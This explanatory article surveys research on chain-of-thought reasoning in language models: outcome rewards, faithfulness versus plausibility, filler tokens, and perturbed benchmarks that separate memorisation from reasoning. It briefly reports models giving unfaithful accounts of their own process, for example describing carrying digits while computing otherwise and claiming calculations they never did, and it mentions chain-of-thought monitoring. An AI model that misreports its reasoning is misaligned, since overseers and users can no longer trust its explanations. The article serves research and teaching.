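# Does explaining its reasoning make a language model's answers more reliable, and how can memorisation pass for reasoning?

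## What is an explanation from a language model supposed to add?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads the text so far as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set these by pre-training, which adjusts the weights to improve the program's predictions on example text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions.

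This procedure does not require an explanation. Asked for the capital of France, a model can answer "Paris" immediately. On harder questions, many current systems write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A user can prompt an ordinary model to do this with a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models don't need the instruction because their developers have trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

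Written steps might matter because they let a model carry a computation beyond a single pass. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so its depth stays the same however hard the problem is. But text that the model has already written becomes input to the next pass. A model multiplying two long numbers can write down a partial product and use it forty tokens later. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reasoning on this point. Most current language models are transformers, and the paper cites a theorem that, in an idealised setting, a transformer allowed to write t(n) steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps. The theorem concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model actually uses its written steps in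 this way.

### Paying for the right answer

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others. With an outcome reward, the signal depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out a nearly pure case. For each training question the model writes 16 separate solutions. A rule-based program compares each final answer with the known one (for code, it runs tests) and assigns a reward r. The algorithm then scores every solution against its siblings:

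A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the scores do not differ and the question gives no signal. DeepSeek added a format reward of equal weight, which checks that the reasoning sits between the prescribed markers. Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. The developers chose not to reward quality because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

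During training, the first version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

The score A_i applies to a whole solution, so if a mistake precedes a right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, argue that outcome rewards are partly responsible for what they call false positives, solutions whose final answer is correct but whose steps do not justify it.

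### Sixteen sixty-fourths

An old piece of bad arithmetic reduces the fraction 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below. This leaves 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) opens with an anecdote, retold by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in which the same "simplification" appears in a probability course for engineers.

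Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, give the exact condition under which the trick works. Let the numerator have the digits a and b, and the denominator the digits b and c. The fraction is then (10a + b)/(10b + c), and striking out b leaves a/c. The two are equal exactly when

(10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c)

For 16/64 the left side is 16 × 4 = 64 and the right side is 1 × 64 = 64. For 12/24 the left side is 12 × 4 = 48 and the right side is 1 × 24 = 24, so the trick fails. Cancelling the 2s gives 1/4, but the true value is 1/2. There are 720 ways to choose three non-zero digits that are not all the same, and only four satisfy the condition, giving 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The trick would get full marks on a test made up of only those four fractions.

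The answer 1/4 doesn't show how the solver simplified 16/64. A second problem can expose the method if cancelling digits gives the wrong answer there, as it does for 12/24 but not for 19/95. The written step "cancel the 6s" exposes the method without a second problem, but only if the solver writes down what it did. A solver could cancel the digits and then write "divide top and bottom by 16", which is correct arithmetic but a false account of how it got the answer.

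### Correct, valid, legible, faithful

"The model explained its answer well" can mean several things. The answer is *correct* if it matches the truth. The steps are *valid*, as Nwadike and colleagues define the term, if each one is right under the rules of the problem's domain and all of them are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They are *legible* to the degree that a reader, or a weaker model, can easily check them and spot errors. They are *faithful* to the degree that they reflect what produced the answer.

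Fractions are enough to pull these apart. Each solver in the table fails on one property and passes on the other three.

| What the solver does | Correct | Valid | Legible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and writes that down | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and writes "divide by 16" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Misreads 12/24 as 12/42, reduces it properly to 2/7 and shows the work | no | yes | yes | yes |
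| Divides 16 and 64 by 16 and records it in a private shorthand | yes | yes | no | yes |

Validity and correctness are the hardest pair to separate. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so a valid solution with a wrong answer must start from a false premise, such as the misread fraction. There are many more ways for a solution with a wrong step to reach the right answer. Nwadike and colleagues suggest reporting two scores for validity: the average share of steps that pass a check, and the share of solutions in which every step passes. A ten-step solution with one bad step contributes 0.9 to the first score and 0 to the second.

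The invented solver who writes "divide by 16" has a real counterpart in one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the model's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit, and then combined to give 95. When asked about its method, the model described the procedure taught in schools, in which the 1 is carried. This explanation is correct, valid and legible, but it does not describe what the network did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without that guide.

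This case is limited because the model gave its explanation after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can feed into it. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A model's stated reasoning is sometimes faithful. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the same research team found internal signs of the intermediate step that the model wrote down, the square root of 64. When the model needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the team found no evidence of it.

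### Plausibility

A reader who sees only an explanation's text can't directly see how the model reached its answer, and is likely to judge the explanation by how convincing it is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction, calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the contrast to earlier work, including Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as possible, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit their audience. Jacovi and Goldberg added the demand that researchers stop measuring one property and reporting it as the other.

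Their example of the danger is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then relies on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

In their second example, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input to "explain" each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlighted text would have played no part in producing the answer. So an explanation can help people without being faithful, and an experiment in which people improve doesn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi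 and Goldberg also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness by eye, since anyone who could do that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a search for counterexamples will always find some.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

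Plausibility is also easy to confuse with legibility, because clear prose contributes to both. Legibility makes errors easier to find, but plausibility makes readers less inclined to look for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example adapted from real model outputs. A riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then gives a numbered list explaining how every clue fits, including the claim that sugar, though white, looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on the coffee bean. Its steps are also flawed. In one, it claims that the pencil and the candle fit well because height and drowning have no bearing on how people make them, which is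 nearly incoherent.

### Memory, guesswork and inference

The written steps may not be the source of an answer, and Nwadike and colleagues offer working definitions of the main processes that could produce it. Memorisation is the capacity to reproduce, almost exactly, a sequence of tokens that the model has seen before, and it usually fails if the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot work out. Reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the question to the answer, in which each result helps to determine the next step and when to stop. Between the two they place "comprehension", the completion of a familiar pattern by association, as when a question about going "where the people were"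 leads to the option "populated areas".

Memorisation can be defined narrowly, as reproducing training text token for token. That definition excludes a model that has stored the worked solution to a standard exercise and puts new numbers into it, even though the model is retrieving the solution rather than deriving it. A wider definition is more useful for judging answers. Under it, memorisation means producing an answer or a solution by retrieving it, or a close template of it, from the training data.

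Guessing means settling on an answer without having retrieved or derived it. A blind guess is right one time in four on a four-option question and one time in a thousand on an AIME problem, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, though few guesses are completely blind. Inference here means deriving an answer from other things known, although engineers also use the word for running a trained model. Anthropic tested for inference by asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas on the way to the answer, and when they replaced it with California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. This suggests that the model derived the answer rather than retrieving "Austin" as a stored reply to that question.

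Even this clean case involves memory, since the model learned in training that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital. Reasoning and memory are hard to separate in other cases too. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may need real search to solve the next problem, while the second may need only something like muscle memory. The two could write identical solutions despite their different histories. A model that can state a fact in one direction may also fail when the question is reversed, so answering a reworded question correctly already takes more than repeating stored text. The distinction between reasoning and memory is pressing because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which can turn a test of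 reasoning into a test of memory even when the test itself stays the same.

### Two claims

People who ask a model to show its reasoning are usually relying on one of two claims, and often on both without separating them.

One claim is that writing out the reasoning improves the answer. Reasoning models are built on this premise. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, described reinforcement learning as teaching the model to think productively with its chain of thought. The claim could be true even if every chain of thought were an unreadable mixture of languages. Researchers can test it by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the steps, on problems it cannot simply have memorised.

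The other claim is that reading the reasoning shows whether the answer deserves trust. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI said that the chain of thought lets people read the model's mind, assuming it is "faithful and legible". Fifteen months later, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company said that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Accuracy figures cannot settle this claim. Valid steps that a reader can check are enough to show that an answer follows, even if the model reached it another way. But predicting whether the model will get other questions right requires knowing how it reached the answer. For example, a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes is right, but it would get 12/24 wrong by cancelling the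 twos.

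## Does writing out steps make answers more accurate?

Researchers were training language models to write out their working several years before reasoning models appeared. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) noted that models that could write a correct computer program often could not predict its output, and that they struggled to add long numbers. So they trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 giving a 6 and a carried 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 giving 8, and then the answer, 86.

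The models were trained to add numbers of one to eight digits. With a scratchpad, they could also solve some nine- and ten-digit sums, and larger models solved more. Models trained on sums without written steps failed completely at those lengths. On polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when the models had only 374 real Python tasks to learn from, the one with a scratchpad predicted 5% of outputs correctly, compared with 10% for the one that answered directly.

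Soon afterwards, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large enough model does not need special training. They put eight worked examples before each question, and the model copied the format. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Answer only | With steps |
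|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models got worse because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Writing out steps also did little for problems that need only one operation. PaLM scored 94.1% on these problems with or without steps.

### Learning from one's own right answers

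Worked solutions are expensive to collect. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found a way to make a model produce its own, starting from about ten examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If it now reaches that answer, the program keeps the rationale and deletes the hint.
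4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then repeat the loop with the improved model until accuracy stops rising.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, STaR reached 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone.

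The filter in step 2 is an early form of outcome reward, and Zelikman and colleagues show that the loop approximates reinforcement learning. Because the filter checks only the final answer, it keeps bad rationales that end in right answers, and a blind guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time. When the researchers sampled answers more randomly to collect more data, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. They call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

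In step 3, the model builds an argument backwards from a hint, then trains on that argument as if it had led to the answer. For example, the question might be where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint "grocery cart". Training this way can teach useful reasoning, but it also gives the model practice in justifying an answer it already has. It may also make the model less reliable. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

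### What an extra token buys

A model can write more steps for a harder problem, and later passes can use earlier results, such as the carried 1 in the sum above. Nye and colleagues also noted that a written digit is exactly a 6 or a 7, so the network's small numerical errors do not build up from step to step, as they might if it passed along an unrounded value.

Theorists have since worked out how much writing out steps can help. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results show that transformers that don't write out steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input becomes. Following five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps is probably outside this class, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. In *The Expressive Power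 of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked what changes as the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Steps allowed | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; it still cannot test whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of memory states can, including the cups |
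| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the upper rows assume standard conjectures about computation. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a few extra words on a long problem may add very little. They also proved that a Turing machine can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² time, which limits how much computational power the steps can add.

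*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that this growth never levels off. For any reasonable limit of at least n steps, raising the limit slightly, such as from n to n^1.01, lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. If the two limits were equally powerful, padding the inputs with meaningless symbols would extend the equality to larger and larger limits, until it contradicted a classical theorem that a Turing machine can solve more problems when given more time.

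None of these theorems shows that a trained model puts useful results in its steps. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores earlier results for later use but does not check the move from one step to the next. A model can therefore reuse a wrong carry in arithmetic as easily as a correct one.

### Where the gain appears

If writing out steps helps a model carry out a computation, it should help most on problems that consist of computation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this using 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or finding shortest paths, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

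Their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models, showed the same pattern. Writing out steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but by almost nothing on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving those equations. Writing out steps helped mostly with execution. But models did better when they wrote the plan and passed it to a solver program, so on these problems written steps were partly a substitute for a calculator. Comparing written steps with direct answers also favours the steps, because writing them uses more computation. A fairer test would use the same amount of computation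 for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

All of this evidence concerns prompted models from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models have had far more training in using their steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports how well a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B find the first mistake in a written solution. The reasoning version scored 50.8% on solutions to word-sorting problems, against 2.8% for the non-reasoning version, and 76.8% against 57.2% on logical deduction. On multi-step arithmetic the scores were almost the same, at 76.4% and 76.0%. The gain therefore varied widely even within symbolic material. Because the two versions had different training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

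Longer reasoning is not a reliable sign of better reasoning either. In the maze tests of *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 on its low-effort setting solved 92 mazes, using about 1,100 tokens per solved maze. Gemini 3 Flash solved 53 and used 14 times as many tokens in total. Because these are different models, we can't infer whether either would do worse with less thinking. Neither this test nor the Qwen comparison measures how much current reasoning models gain on factual or everyday questions. Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain on such questions, but that finding may be out of date.

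### Dots in place of steps

Writing out steps gives a model both more passes through the network and meaningful text to use when it answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by prompting LaMDA 137B to write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with real ones. In another test, they put the reasoning after the answer, where it could not contribute to the answer but might still prompt the model to draw on relevant knowledge. The model scored 6.1%, so both the content of the steps and their position mattered for this model.

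Dots may still help, though. A dot records no result, but the network runs all its layers at that position and can use the internal states computed there at later positions. This lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't provide a longer chain of steps in which each written result feeds the next.

Models do not easily learn to use the extra computation that filler dots allow. In one experiment in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), researchers trained models on a mixture of dot sequences and real reasoning steps tailored to each problem. On problems of length 12 and 14, the dots did not raise accuracy above the baseline. One model scored above 95% on problems of length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

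More recent models get some benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested filler placed between the question and the answer. The prompt included five examples that also contained filler. On two-fact addition, fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question had no effect. This fits the idea that the model computes at the filler positions, since it cannot work on a question it hasn't read yet.

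These gains are modest, but they suggest that a chain of thought can be an incomplete record of the model's work. The model did something useful while writing fifty dots, and a reader can't learn from the dots what it was. The model could do the same hidden work while writing ordinary prose.

### Training on the wrong steps

Another way to test whether the content of the steps matters is to train a model on steps that are wrong or irrelevant. Mazes suit this test because a program can check every line. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes models that learn to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid by imitating A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open" list of cells to explore and a "closed" list of cells it has dealt with. For each cell, it records the distance travelled from the start, g, and an estimate of the remaining distance, h. The training text lists these operations line by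 line, then gives the correct path.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also reports results for models trained on swapped traces, in which the steps belong to a different maze from the one in the question. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two. A trace for another maze contains no useful information about this one, so its content can't explain how the model found the correct path. The paper suggests that the models may benefit from having a consistent pattern to fit. These models were trained on only one kind of puzzle, and a general model writing about algebra may depend on its steps much more.

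Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, ran a related experiment on mathematics and programming. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on one solution per problem, taken either from those with correct final answers or from those with incorrect ones. For comparison, they also trained on correct solutions written by people. The table shows the best accuracy that the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion weights, reached on each test.

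| Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH500 (competition maths) | MBPP (programming) | Countdown (reach a target number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 29% | 17% | 22% | none available |
| Model, right answer | 38% | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| Model, wrong answer | 40% | 19% | 26% | 16% |

The small model learned more from a larger, related model's solutions with wrong answers than from correct human solutions on all three tests where both existed. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. First, text from a related model is closer to what the small model would write itself, so the small model learns more easily from it. When the larger model reworded the human solutions without changing their content, the small model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20%. Second, a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. The researchers read ten such solutions and found only minor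 problems in six.

They then asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH500 was 23% with no flawed solutions in the training data, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The model had scored 12% before any of this training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

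The comparison between 19% and 8% is the most informative because every solution in both sets ended in a wrong answer, so the sets differed mainly in the quality of their steps. That quality clearly mattered here, which limits how far one can generalise from the mazes. A model can gain from irrelevant steps in one narrow task and still do worse with bad ones in another. In Countdown, right-answer solutions also produced more than twice the accuracy of wrong-answer ones, which shows that correctness matters more when a problem needs an exact sequence of operations.

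### Editing the steps midway

Training experiments show what a model can learn from. To study how models treat the steps they are writing, von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through their chains of thought. They chose 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their models could solve, along with smaller sets in science and logic. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. Two edits were harmless: a paraphrase and a correct step from another model. The other five inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated chain of thought. The model then continued from the edited text eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight answers were right.

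Most models recovered from nearly every disruption to their reasoning. The strongest two kept more than 99% accuracy after as many as five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between them. The models often recovered by expressing doubt. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Recovery also made the reasoning longer. Inserting a Wikipedia passage lengthened the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a strong model, by 167%, while inserting a wrong step lengthened it by 16%.

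Paraphrasing the steps reduced accuracy on mathematics more than any other edit, even though it kept their meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unedited reasoning, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Paraphrasing at the earliest point also shortened the reasoning by around 60% in most models. So accuracy depended on the style of the steps as well as on what they claimed. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other edits changed only the last step.

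In a further test, one model took over another's chain after an edit 30% of the way through. Robustness depended far more on which model finished the chain than on which started it. QwQ-32B reached 99.3% robustness when continuing its own chains and 97.1% on those of a much weaker model with 1.5 billion weights. The weaker model reached 65.3% on its own chains and 67.1% on QwQ-32B's.

A model may recover from a bad step by using its steps carefully, detecting the mistake and correcting it. Or it may largely ignore the step and work from the question again, which would be easy on problems it could already solve. The final score is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence about whether the model's answer was already determined before it wrote the steps.

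Every experiment that measures only accuracy has the same problem. A higher score shows that writing the text helped, but it doesn't by itself show that the steps are valid or that the model used them as written. The improvement may also have come from computation that the text doesn't record, or from a familiar style.

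## Do correct answers survive when a familiar problem is changed?

Two cars leave cities 300 km apart at the same time and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. Exercises like this are common in homework, so a model that gets it right may have derived the answer, or it may have put the three numbers into a solution memorised from its training data. Changing the problem can help tell which it did.

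Some changes to the exercise should leave the answer the same, and others should change it. The table shows what three idealised solvers would do with altered versions of it.

| Change | Right answer | Has stored the exact text | Has stored the worked solution | Works from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries replace the cars | 2.3 hours | may fail | right | right |
| The speeds become 50 and 100 km/h | 2 hours | wrong | right | right |
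| The cars drive away from each other | they never meet | wrong | wrong | right |

Only reversing the cars distinguishes a solver that reasons from one that reuses a stored solution, just as 12/24 reveals a solver that cancels digits. Real models don't fit these three types as neatly, and a wrong answer to an altered problem can have other causes. The new problem may be harder, for example, or the model may treat the change as a typing error and answer the original question.

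### New numbers and extra sentences

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues automated changes to names and numbers by turning GSM8K word problems into templates. In a template of the car exercise, the distance would be D and the speeds u and v, so the answer would be D/(u + v). A program can then fill in new values and compute the right answer each time. For example, 450 km with speeds of 70 and 80 km/h gives 3 hours, and 240 km with speeds of 50 and 70 km/h gives 2 hours.

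A solver that understands the method should do about equally well on every version. But the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested were more accurate on some versions of a problem than on others, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Their accuracy also fell and became more variable when extra clauses made the problems slightly harder. Uneven scores don't prove memorisation, though, because some numbers are harder to work with. For example, a distance of 417 km with speeds of 58 and 81 km/h also gives 3 hours, but the division is less obvious.

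Sun and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving the calculation alone and adding irrelevant sentences. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. They inserted either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint". A single sentence without a number made little difference to most models. Sentences with numbers lowered accuracy more, especially for small models. OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 95.7% with one such sentence, and to 93.9% when there were twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones. The much smaller Gemma-2-2b fell from 63.5% to 47.5% and then to 12.0%. The weaker models seem to have used numbers simply because they appeared in the problem, while o3 mostly ignored the irrelevant ones.

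In another test, Sun and colleagues deleted the final question from each problem. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorised templates. This is weak evidence, because a person who read about Josh's house could also guess that the missing question was about his profit.

### Changes that break the method

A model that has memorised a general solution can still answer correctly when only the numbers in a problem change. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested changes that make the original method fail. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. They edited as little as possible and made sure that both variants had new answers. The simple variant can be solved with the original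 method, while the hard variant needs a different one. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

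The simple changes made little difference to most models. In an earlier study, whose best model was GPT-4, changing the numbers in MATH problems reduced accuracy by 58% to 80% in relative terms. Huang and colleagues interpret the difference between the two results as progress.

One hard variant shows how a familiar solution can mislead. In the original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must sit between the other two. That person can be in any of the 10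 seats, and the other two can be arranged in 2 ways, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly, then wrote that they mean all three people sit consecutively, and answered 1/12. The conditions do require consecutive seats, but they also fix who sits in the middle. In 20 attempts, the model got the problem right half the time, and 30% of its mistakes followed this pattern. So it could solve the new problem but sometimes solved the old one instead.

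The hard variants require more mathematics by design, so memorisation cannot account for the whole drop. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model solved an easier version but failed the hard one. From 20 such errors, they estimated that memorised assumptions or techniques caused 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rest were ordinary errors, such as miscalculations and missed cases. For most models, fewer than 10% of errors on hard variants repeated the original problem's answer. The sample is small, but it suggests the full drop greatly overstates how much these models relied on memory.

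The researchers also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. On the hard variants it fixed many errors but introduced many new ones, so most models gained less than 5 points overall. Because the researchers supplied the familiar solution themselves, this is more direct evidence that such a solution can cause errors.

MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, was one clear case of memorisation. MATH has separate sets of problems for training and testing models. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set and 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple variants, it solved 7.3% for the training set and 7.8% for the test set. The advantage disappeared even though the variants need the same method, so the training problems can't just have been easier.

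### Changes that look like mistakes

The car exercise and its reversed version come from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from the internet, then changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution, and they could not just swap numbers.

On the 158 pairs of text problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% on the originals and 22.7% on the altered versions. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% and 29.9%. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the drop here than in MATH-Perturb, since recognising that two cars will never meet takes no calculation. Writing a long chain of thought did not help on the altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it, although extended reasoning raised its score on the originals.

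The models might still have assumed that the changes were typos. To test this, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on altered problems to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only to 26.3%. Across all models, the average drop from the original scores shrank from 52.0 to 46.9 points. So models do treat some changes as typos, but this explains only a small part of the drop, at least if they took the instruction seriously. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that it had made models pedantic. For example, they refused to judge whether a game was fair because the question didn't define fairness.

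The models may also have treated every question as solvable. Of the 158 altered problems, 32 have no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 identified fewer than 10% of the unsolvable ones. That is a serious weakness, but it differs from reproducing a particular memorised solution.

The altered Chinese exercise clearly says that the cars drive apart, but the paper's English translation says that they travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars approaching each other. o1 also failed on the translation, but this ambiguity makes that failure weaker evidence.

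Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The task is to find the probability that two of them collide. In the variant, "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the probability is 0 because they all walk the same way round.

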